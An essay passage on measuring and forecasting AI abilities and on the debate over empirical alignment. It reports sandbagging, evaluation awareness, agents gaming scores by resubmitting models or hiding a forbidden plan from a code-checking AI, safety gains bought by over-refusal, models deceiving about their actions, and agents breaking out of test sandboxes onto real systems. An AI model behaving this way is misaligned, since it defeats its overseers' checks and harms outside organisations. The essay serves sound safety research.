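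Epoch's index can also help forecast the scores of models that don't exist yet. ADeLe can't do this because each predictor needs a record of one model's answers. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI used data up to December 2025 to estimate that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so thirteen months at that rate gives about 166 for September 2026. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a score of 167 for OpenAI's new model. The extrapolation is good, although choosing GPT-5 as the starting point benefits from hindsight. But a correct forecast of 167 would not have shown whether the new model was better at chemistry or at law.

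### Abilities with no scale

ADeLe covers only text questions whose answers a computer can grade. Zhou and colleagues list navigation, images and robotics among the gaps, and say that their items provide little evidence about tasks where a model has to interact and adapt. Playing Pokémon is such a task, so ADeLe does not yet explain why a model that is good at mathematics would be bad at Pokémon.

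A profile of 18 abilities doesn't show whether a nineteenth is missing, just as Mendeleev's table had no gaps for the noble gases. Researchers may discover a missing ability only when a model fails or succeeds at a task in a way its profile doesn't explain.

The scales also need higher levels, because the best models in the study still had a fair chance of success at level 5 and current models are considerably stronger. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics, from 5 to 10+, for items that the first set rates at 5+, and this would leave the old ratings unchanged.

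### The software around the model

A score can also depend on the harness, the program that connects a model to a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. A harness passes each state of the game to the model, carries out the model's moves and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still see.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model can see.

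We can compare this gap with progress between models by converting the scores to log-odds, the quantity that ability minus demand is supposed to predict. The best score when the test came out in March 2026 was 0.5 per cent. Six months of new models raised it to 62.7 per cent, a rise of 5.8 in log-odds. Changing the harness raised it from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent, a rise of 6.4, so the harness made at least as much difference as the new models. The comparison is rough, because log-odds are very sensitive to small differences near 0 and 100 per cent, but it shows that "the ability of GPT-6 Astra" is not well defined until someone specifies the harness.

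Which score to use depends on the purpose. Someone comparing two companies' models needs the score from the standard harness, while someone predicting what customers can do with Astra needs to know which software they will have. Chemists faced a similar problem with ammonia catalysts, whose yield depended on temperature and pressure, but they knew to report both conditions.

### Forecasts that ran too low

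Forecasters have often underestimated progress in benchmark scores. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict results on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems on which the best score was then about 7 per cent. Their median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7 per cent, but the actual result was 50.3 per cent, as Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

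AI experts have made similar mistakes. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert predicted that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. The institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

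The shape of the logistic curve may explain part of this. Suppose a benchmark's difficulty is fixed and the best model's capability rises by one unit every six months. If the first score is 1 per cent, the next five will be about 3, 7, 17, 35 and 60 per cent. A forecaster who draws a straight line through the first two scores will expect the next three to be 5, 7 and 9 per cent. The actual scores will look like a sudden acceleration, even though capability has risen at a constant rate.

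A forecaster who knows the curve still has to estimate how fast capability will rise and how hard the benchmark is, and scores near zero are a poor guide to difficulty. The score of 0.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 was consistent with a long period of low scores, as well as with the rise to 62.7 per cent six months later.

### From abilities to propensities

A propensity is what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. A model may be able to write a convincing lie but rarely do so. Zhou and colleagues encourage other researchers to extend the rubrics to propensities and values, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reuses ADeLe's demand ratings to study propensities.

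The curve for abilities doesn't directly fit a trait like caution. More logical ability never makes a logic problem harder, but an assistant can fail by being so cautious that it refuses to explain which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, or so bold that it explains how to make a poison. A curve that rises to a plateau and then falls could describe this, with the edges of the plateau depending on the request. A researcher would then have to estimate two limits for each item instead of one demand level.

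Propensities are also harder to test than capabilities. An exam can show that a student can do algebra, but it is a poor way to find out whether he cheats when nobody is watching.

### Tests that a model can recognise

A model has evaluation awareness when it detects that it is being tested, and it may then behave differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The best model had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

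Chemists never had to worry that testing an element's properties would change them. Gallium has the same density whether or not someone is checking Mendeleev's prediction, so Lecoq de Boisbaudran could correct his first figure by measuring more carefully.

For abilities, the problem mostly affects low scores. A model can't fake solving a hard problem, so a high score is good evidence of ability as long as the answers weren't in its training data. But a model can get an easy problem wrong on purpose. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues showed that models could, when instructed, score badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their normal scores on other tests. ADeLe would give such a model a low ability rating, and its forecasts would hold only while the model kept underperforming.

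When a test measures propensities, good results deserve more doubt than bad ones. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test may have a perfect record that provides little evidence about how it behaves at other times. A larger test set doesn't help if the model recognises the new items too, just as BASF would have learned little about its new fertiliser by blasting more of the old one. Testers can make their items more realistic, for example by reusing requests from real conversations, but they then have to check that the model can't distinguish the items from real use.

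## Tables of learning methods and trial-and-error search in machine learning

Catalogues of features and scales of ability describe networks that are already trained. Researchers have also tried using classification and screening to decide how to train new ones. One group arranged training methods in a table and used it to design a new method. Screening is much more common, and AI agents now do some of it, including searching for ways to make models behave better.

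### A table with an equation behind it

Representation learning means training a network to turn each input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar inputs. In *I-Con*, Alshammari, Hershey and colleagues (2025) proved that more than 20 methods of doing this minimise the same quantity, and arranged the methods in a grid that MIT presented as a periodic table of machine learning.

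For any item *i*, the researcher fixes in advance the probability *p*(*j*|*i*) that item *j* counts as its neighbour. The network's lists of numbers imply probabilities of their own, *q*(*j*|*i*). Training brings *q* as close to *p* as possible by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} p(j\mid i)\,\ln\frac{p(j\mid i)}{q(j\mid i)}$$

where *N* is the number of items. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose a photograph of a cat has two possible neighbours, another cat with probability 0.9 and a lorry with probability 0.1. If the network gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. It falls to zero when the network gives 0.9 and 0.1.

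Each column of the table is a way of choosing *p*, and each row is a way of calculating *q*. Two well-known methods show how this works:

- SimCLR, from 2020, makes altered copies of each photograph by cropping or recolouring it. Under *p*, only copies of the same photograph are neighbours. Under *q*, neighbours are items whose lists of numbers are close together.
- K-means, from 1967, sorts data into clusters. Under *p*, neighbours are items that are close together in the original data. Under *q*, they are items in the same cluster.

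The cell in SimCLR's column and k-means's row was empty. A method that filled it would sort photographs into clusters so that altered copies of the same photograph end up together. Alshammari and colleagues built such a method and improved it with two ideas from elsewhere in the table. They gave every item a small chance of being a neighbour, because two photographs treated as unrelated might show the same thing, and they counted neighbours of neighbours.

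They tested it on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, without showing it the class labels. The score is the percentage of photographs in the right class when clusters are matched to classes in the way that makes this percentage highest.

| Size of the underlying network | Best earlier method | New method, without the additions | With the additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.8 | 55.5 | 57.8 |
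| Medium | 58.6 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| Large | 60.2 | 65.7 | 67.5 |

The gains were 1.0, 6.1 and 7.4 points, though the strongest earlier method, TEMI, has no published result for the large network. The paper's abstract gives a gain of 8 per cent and its text gives gains of 4.5 and 7.8 points over TEMI, but these figures do not match its results table.

Mendeleev estimated the atomic weight, density and oxide of elements missing from his table. An empty cell in the I-Con table has a formula that the equation guarantees is a valid objective to minimise, but the table doesn't estimate how well the resulting method will work. Alshammari and colleagues had to build their new method to find out, and on the small network it performed worse than TEMI until they added the first of the two improvements. They report results for only this one new cell, so it isn't clear how often an empty cell yields a good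 method.

In this respect the table is more like Cayley's counts of possible alcohols, which also came from a rule for combining parts. But a ninth alcohol would have refuted Cayley's count, whereas a training method that does not fit the equation is left out of the table. The number of rows and columns isn't fixed either, since anyone can propose another way of choosing neighbours. *Beyond I-Con* (2025) explores replacements for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds another dimension. The mathematics behind the table describes each method's training objective but does not explain what a network learns when trained on it, so it is not a mechanistic theory of networks.

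### Layers that nobody could explain

Most language models are transformers, in which simple layers alternate with layers that combine information from different words. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Shazeer replaced the simple layers with gated ones, in which one set of numbers multiplies another to control how much of it gets through. The average score on a set of language tests rose from 72.8 to 74.0 with the basic gated layer. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success of these layers, "as all else, to divine benevolence."

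*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) re-tested many such changes under the same conditions and confirmed the improvement. The standard transformer finished training with an error of 1.865, while two of the gated versions reached 1.834 and 1.807. Other changes to the same layers made no difference or raised the error, to as high as 1.967. The Evolved Transformer, the best design from an earlier automated search, did slightly worse than the standard design, at 1.890, but used less computation.

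Six years after Shazeer's paper, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons for gated layers' success as poorly understood. The effect of potash in BASF's catalyst went unexplained for far longer.

### Optimisers that lost their lead

An optimiser is the rule that turns a network's measured error into changes to its weights. Most developers of language models use one called AdamW. Researchers have proposed many replacements, usually claiming that AdamW needs between 1.4 and 2 times as much training text to reach the same error. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten of the replacements with AdamW on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights.

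Wen and colleagues found that many of the claims rested on a poor comparison. Every optimiser has settings, such as the size of its steps, and several research groups had run AdamW with settings copied from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 model. Changing the step size alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million weights. Wen's team therefore tuned every optimiser separately before comparing them.

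| Optimiser | Claimed speed-up | Measured, up to about 0.5 billion weights | Measured, 1.2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2× | about 1.3× | about 1.1× |
| Soap | 1.4× | about 1.3× | about 1.1× |
| Mars | 2× | under 1.2× | not tested |
| Sophia | 2× | none of significance | not tested |

No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at any model size. At 1.2 billion weights, the remaining speed advantage no longer came with better performance on other tests, where the model trained with AdamW averaged 67.2 per cent and the one trained with Muon 67.0. Wen and colleagues predict from the trend that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights, but they did not train a model of that size. The developers of Kimi K2, a far larger model, still chose a version of Muon.

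The ranking also depended on the training conditions. Muon was best when models were trained on up to about four times the usual amount of text for their size, but Soap and another optimiser, Kron, did better at eight times the usual amount. A concurrent study by another group ranked Mars above Muon. Wen and colleagues think this was largely because that group's models processed less text between weight updates.

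Wen and colleagues did extrapolate successfully in one case. They fitted a curve to AdamW's best settings on smaller models and used it to predict the best settings at 1.2 billion weights. The predicted settings gave an error within 0.003 of the lowest found by a full search. This was a single check, but it suggests that one optimiser's best settings may change more predictably with model size than the ranking of optimisers does.

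### Searching for ways to fix ten failures

In these experiments, researchers screened for lower error. Some have begun to screen for better behaviour in the same way, with AI agents running the tests. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) used an agent to reduce political bias and other faults. The most detailed study so far is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026).

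They chose ten failures for which tests already existed. Four were sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception (stating, under pressure, something the model knows to be false), jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document). The other six were power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, concealing uncertainty and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

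For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the research literature, chose a training method and described it in writing before seeing any result. It then used the method to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the model. The agents shared their results and could build on one another's code. They were not allowed to train on test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and another AI system checked their code for violations. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all.

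Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For a benchmark on which a perfect score is 1, the fraction of the gap that a method closes is

$$c = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

so an improvement from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 80, 50 and 20 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks, its overall score is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 43 per cent. If it makes no progress on one of them, its overall score is zero, however well it does on the others.

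According to Anthropic, where part of the team works, the best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. This check was weak because it could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following got worse under all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points under five of them.

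The agents' search was not blind, since 98 per cent of their methods for sycophancy used one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues could also learn something about why the best methods worked by restricting what the agents could try, much as Mittasch's chemists added substances to pure iron. When the agents could only train the model to imitate example answers, they closed at most 6 per cent of the sycophancy gap. When they could also train it to match the full probabilities that a frozen copy of the model assigned to each word, they closed 19 per cent, compared with 26 per cent with no restrictions. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so the exact figures may not replicate.

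### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

Twenty-eight human safety researchers, who had each published on at least one of the failures, submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures and spent up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Anthropic illustrates this with a chart for deception, in which the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent. The human figure is the average of six ideas, but the agents' figure is their best result, averaged over several runs. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead.

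The humans couldn't test their ideas, while the agents could try about 150 methods for each failure and keep the best. Even if all the methods were equally good, a random error of 4 points in each score would make the best of 150 appear about 10 points better than it really was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They also note that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas.

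On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The agents' advantage probably came from testing and refinement more than from a better starting idea. Chen and colleagues found that agents did no better when they started from a human idea, but all the agents had read the published literature, which is full of human ideas.

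### Tests outside the search

Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the top method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. Some hidden benchmarks differed more than others from the cases the agents knew. The one for prompt injection used a new setting in which the model operates software tools, while the one for power seeking used other games from the same collection.

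They then used Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model generates scenarios, runs conversations with the model under test and grades its worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The chosen methods improved the grade for almost every failure and conversation length, and also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These results are the best evidence that the improvements were real, because nobody had used Petri to choose the methods.

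For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower down the rankings:

| Method's rank on the benchmarks | Deception, audit grade | Prompt injection, audit grade |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile (near the bottom) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The search closed 82 per cent of the gap on its deception benchmarks, but its winning method moved the audit grade for deception only 28 per cent of the way from 7.5 to a perfect 1. In the audit, the winner was no safer than a middling method, and a method near the bottom made the model worse even though it had raised the benchmark score. For prompt injection, the winner moved the audit grade 86 per cent of the way to a perfect score, so the benchmarks were a much better guide to prompt injection than to deception.

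Chen and colleagues say that four methods per failure are too few to show why progress levelled off. There may have been nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, or the small models may have been near the limit of what they could learn. Each method had 100 audits, and even if all of them had been clean, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent by the rule of three.

The results on the hidden tests would have been much worse if the search had used fewer benchmarks. When agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, they closed 71 per cent of the gap on it but only 2 per cent on a second, and they made the model worse on a third. Three similar searches on jailbreaks each raised the score on the benchmark being optimised but, on average, barely changed the scores on the others.

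### Safer by refusing more

Screening for safety can easily favour models that refuse more requests, and a model that refuses every request is useless, even though it will never help anyone make a weapon. Chen and colleagues expected this and, in the jailbreak searches, rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80 per cent of the gap and the accepted ones closed 29 per cent. One rejected model answered only 6 per cent of harmless requests, far below the required minimum of 58 per cent.

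The same thing happened in a larger experiment, in which twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harm at once in a model with 32 billion weights. The search scored 340 versions and rejected 73, including 69 that failed the check on refusals. The best accepted version had a safety score of 22, while the highest-scoring rejected version had a genuine safety score of 48. Without the check, the agents would have delivered that rejected version as their best result.

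Chen and colleagues also found that agents tried to cheat in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others built training data that copied a test's format, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI system that approved their code. One resubmission reached the top three for its failure, but none of the cheating methods was among those reported. These figures cover only the attempts the monitoring caught.

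In a final experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, they had closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But this time the agents were optimising for Petri's measure, so it was no longer an independent test. The two models may differ more on behaviour that Petri doesn't cover.

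### Measuring ammonia and measuring honesty

BASF wanted ammonia, and its chemists measured how much of it each catalyst produced. A faulty instrument could have misled them, but a catalyst could raise the reading only by producing more ammonia. They also knew the highest possible yield from thermodynamics, so a reading above it would have exposed a mistake. They tested separately how long a catalyst would last, because the yield did not show this.

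Chen and colleagues wanted models that behave well in use, but they scored models on graded answers to test prompts. The agents could raise the score by making a model more honest, but also by making it refuse more, by imitating the format of the test or by getting lucky. A model could also learn to behave well only when it detects a test. In the larger experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected models that more often remarked that they were being tested, but this check would have missed a model that detected the test without saying so.

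The researchers could block only the shortcuts they had thought of. The benchmarks, the hidden test and the audit give some protection against others, because a trick that works on one is less likely to work on all. That protection is weaker if they all miss the same kind of trick. Claude models ran the search, checked the code, and conducted and graded the audits, so an error of judgement common to Claude models could have gone unnoticed at every stage.

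Chen and colleagues seem to have become more careful about this. In an earlier version, titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The later version says that benchmarks or evaluations fixed in advance decide this, and its title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". The new wording is more accurate because people chose the benchmarks, and AI models grade the answers on many of them.

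Chen and colleagues accept that benchmarks and audits are only proxies for behaviour in real use. They did not test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally go through. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research on problems whose answers are hard to check could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if the agents are not trying to cause harm. Chen and colleagues avoided most hard-to-check problems by choosing failures that already had benchmarks.

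Someone still had to decide what those benchmarks should cover, and that decision is hard to check. The deception benchmarks test whether a model lies under pressure. Chen and colleagues left lying on instruction out of the hidden test because they regard it as a separate mechanism that a fix for lying under pressure may not affect. If nobody has yet observed a failure, the agents have no benchmark score to improve.

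## Whether prediction of this kind is enough for alignment

Chen and colleagues' agents worked on failures that already had tests. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of measurement and correction, without a theory of networks, will be enough to keep much more capable systems safe.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google accepted a prize at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and told the audience that "machine learning has become alchemy", as Synced (2017) reported. Yann LeCun of Facebook, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called this insulting and wrong. He argued that working inventions have "almost always preceded" the theory behind them, as telescopes preceded the theory of optics and steam engines preceded thermodynamics. He wrote that theorists like simple problems and take up a complicated one only when it has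 become important in practice.

LeCun thought the demand for theory had already done damage. Researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked, because nobody could prove that training one would converge on a solution. They studied methods with proofs instead. LeCun compared this to looking for car keys under a street light after losing them somewhere else.

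But the rigour Rahimi wanted was mainly "better empiricism", not proofs, as his colleague Benjamin Recht (2017) explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy*. They wanted controlled experiments instead of "trying things until they work". In some of their examples, changing only the order in which a computer added numbers led training to a very different solution. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important and asked for simple experiments that newcomers could learn from. Mittasch's chemists did experiments of this kind when they added substances to pure iron one at a time.

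Both sides therefore accepted that practice can come before theory, and they were arguing about how to make progress rather than how to avoid disasters. LeCun's examples show that useful machines often came first, but not that they were safe. Steam boilers burst and early aeroplanes crashed while engineers were learning, but other engineers always survived to improve the design.

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind distinguishes scientific understanding from operational rigour, his term for making a system perform reliably. BASF had a reliable ammonia catalyst for decades with little understanding of how it worked. Developers who rely on testing hope to achieve alignment the same way.

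### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues think theory is catching up, and call the theory they expect "learning mechanics". They cite five kinds of evidence, including the exact solutions for simplified networks. The equations for other networks also become simpler as width or depth approaches infinity. A few simple laws describe measurements such as how error falls with scale. Researchers have also learned to separate the effects of training settings, such as step size, from the rest of the process, and have found behaviours that recur across many networks.

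Only part of this is mechanistic theory so far. Simon and colleagues compare the simple laws to those of Kepler and Boyle, who found regularities in measurements that physicists later derived from more basic principles. A law relating error to scale can be very useful for forecasting even if nobody knows why it holds.

Simon and colleagues answer researchers who think networks are too complicated for any theory by noting that physicists describe gases and fluids without following every molecule. To those who think theory is unimportant, they reply that developers already use it to transfer settings from small models to large ones, and that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly.

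Simon and colleagues list better foundations for AI safety among their goals, but the work they describe favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over guarantees about the worst case. They also expect the theory to fail for many small or specially built networks. Developers could use such a theory to predict a model's average error to three decimal places and still not know whether one request in ten million would lead the model to sabotage their work.

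### The first-failure argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) use the alchemy comparison to argue that developers should not build superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at almost every kind of thinking. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a chapter called "An Alchemy, Not a Science". According to the book's *Resources for Chapter 11*, the chapter covers how AI companies are approaching alignment.

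They don't think a science of intelligence is impossible. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to the book, they point out that programmers understand all the principles behind the chess program Deep Blue, because they wrote it by hand. They allow that a model like ChatGPT might still be hard to understand after decades of study, and conclude that scaling such a model up to superintelligence would be an extremely bad idea.

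Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that a superintelligence that turned against people could kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again. Developers therefore have to learn from weaker systems whose failures people can survive. But a weaker system that reasons correctly will conclude that it could not win, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of how a system that could win would behave. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust him with a billion.

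Yudkowsky says he never claimed that theory alone would be enough, and one of his examples shows why it would not. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Fuel and oxidiser vapour had probably leaked slowly, then exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the relevant physics, had experience from earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but they could not reproduce eleven months of spaceflight on the ground.

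Yudkowsky also compares AI researchers to metallurgists before the twentieth century, which he considers more polite than comparing them to alchemists. Those metallurgists mixed and heated metals and recorded which recipes worked, but they could not predict an alloy's crystal structure. He accepts this comparison for an AI researcher who makes no claims about later models. He writes that the comparison would stop being reassuring if the metallurgist were piling up refined uranium in a city and said he had seen no harm from it so far.

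This is a good argument against treating a clean record as proof of safety, but it doesn't show how likely disaster is. Yudkowsky relies on other arguments for that, including his view that training does not reliably produce the goals developers want. Someone who thought alignment was fairly easy could accept that there is only one attempt and still expect it to succeed.

### The case for measuring and correcting

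Several researchers quoted in the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay put more trust in experiments than he does. Paul Christiano expects to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error". Sam Marks argues that models may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to fix the problem. Joe Carlsmith points out that developers can still learn from failures that don't kill everyone.

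In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI reported that a model trained to work on long tasks had failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI noticed the failures during limited internal use and paused access. It then turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before letting some employees use the model again. Dean Ball of OpenAI defended this approach as "careful measurement and monitoring".

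In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that a developer who keeps patching one problem at a time is "sitting on a time bomb". Each patch fixes a failure that somebody noticed, so a model could eventually be left with only the failures that nobody can detect.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI (2026) describes using several layers of safeguards at once, including alignment training, monitoring and sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that limit what a model can reach. If three independent layers each miss one dangerous action in ten, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But if one dangerous action in a hundred exploits a weakness common to all three, the combined failure rate rises to about 11 in a thousand, almost all of it due to that weakness. A capable model might look for such a weakness.

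The best evidence for empirical methods is that they have stopped a release. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. In those tests, the model was more deceptive about its own actions than its predecessor and more inclined to go ahead without permission. The tests caught these faults, but nobody knows how many others they missed. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment training to prevent harm.

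### Small steps and large ones

Developers would have a stronger case if each new system resembled systems they had already studied. In December 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, companies would raise the limits as confidence in safety methods grew. Each prediction would then extend only slightly beyond known systems.

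This kind of prediction requires a variable by which to order models. OpenAI favours perplexity, supplemented by other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A value of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Two models could therefore have similar perplexity but differ greatly in what they can do.

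Even a small update can make a model less honest. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, and anyone who had expected the newer model to be at least as honest as the older one would have been wrong. OpenAI discovered the decline by measuring the new model, so this case does not show that such behaviour can be predicted before training.

Developers could test whether smaller models are a reliable guide to larger ones. Before training a large model, they could use only smaller models to forecast how often it will deceive users or exceed its authority, publish the forecast, and later publish the result. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned run to gather evidence of alignment from smaller ones, which put it in a position to make such a forecast.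 If forecasts failed more often after larger jumps in capability, that would count strongly against relying on smaller models. Accurate forecasts over several large jumps would be encouraging, but they would not establish what happens when a model first becomes able to defeat its developers, because none of the earlier models had that option.

### Failures that give warning

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay calls the dispute quantitative, since almost everyone agrees that developers learn something from weaker models and the question is whether they learn enough. Suppose there are ten kinds of fatal failure, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of first appearing in a harmless form that could serve as a warning. The chance that developers get all ten warnings is about 35 per cent, or about 90 per cent if each failure has a 99 per cent chance of appearing harmlessly first. Nobody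 knows the real numbers, and developers also have to understand each warning and act on it in time.

Developers must still be able to make corrections after something goes wrong. In 1982 NASA sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky uses this to argue that a plan for correcting mistakes can itself fail. An AI system that disabled its monitors or prevented its developers from shutting it down would leave them similarly unable to correct it.

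OpenAI's experience in 2026 partly supports Christiano and Carlsmith. The company noticed serious failures, stopped the systems involved and changed its methods. But its tests had missed the failures of the long-running model, which became known only when employees used it.

A public record of serious failures would help narrow this disagreement. For each failure, developers could report whether they had seen a milder form in an earlier model, and whether they first noticed it in a test, in internal use, or after it had harmed someone. If nearly every failure had given a clear warning in a weaker model, trial and error would look much safer, though no record could prove that the last failure would also give a warning. If a model had hidden a serious fault for months while passing every test, that would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

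### Categories that may not last

Gallium has the same chemical properties however chemists extract it, but alignment researchers can't assume that what they classify is as stable. Dictionaries of features can change when only the random seed changes, and a change in training method could have a larger effect.

Recht noted that practitioners adjust the design of their models until the usual training methods work on them. A faster optimiser can then reduce the training error but make the model worse on new examples. Findings from networks trained only in the usual way might therefore reflect the training method as much as neural networks in general. Simon and colleagues report that universal behaviours have increasingly appeared as developers converged on the same best practices. This is encouraging for anyone studying today's models, but it does not show that the behaviours would persist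 if those practices changed.

OpenAI's long-running model is a small example of this risk. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, including some that the company's tests did not cover.

Monitoring may be especially vulnerable to changes in training methods. A model that writes "I will cheat on this test" in its reasoning is easier to catch than one that cheats without writing this down. OpenAI therefore measures how reliably monitors can detect mistakes and misconduct from a model's reasoning and actions. If a new training method produced models that reasoned without writing down their intentions, a monitor that worked well on earlier models might miss most of the same behaviour.

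Researchers could check whether a classification carries over to a new training method by training two models to similar levels of ability with different methods. They would list the first model's failures, build monitors and find directions in its activations for traits such as malice, then apply the same categories and tools to the second model without adjusting them. If these worked almost as well, the classification would probably still apply after at least that change in method. If they worked much worse, developers would need to redo much of this work whenever they changed how they trained models.

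### Accidents during testing

Mittasch's team could test catalysts in 2-gram samples. AI developers can learn something from small models, but they eventually have to test the full model, and some of these tests caused harm in 2026.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models gained access to real organisations during evaluations. The evaluations were meant to test the models' capabilities under controlled conditions, but the controls were inadequate.

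OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It rebuilt its research systems with several barriers between models and the internet, and has its strongest models try to get past them. In September another agent found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. People survived and learned from all these incidents, as Christiano and Carlsmith would expect, but the incidents also showed that a developer can wrongly believe a test is isolated.

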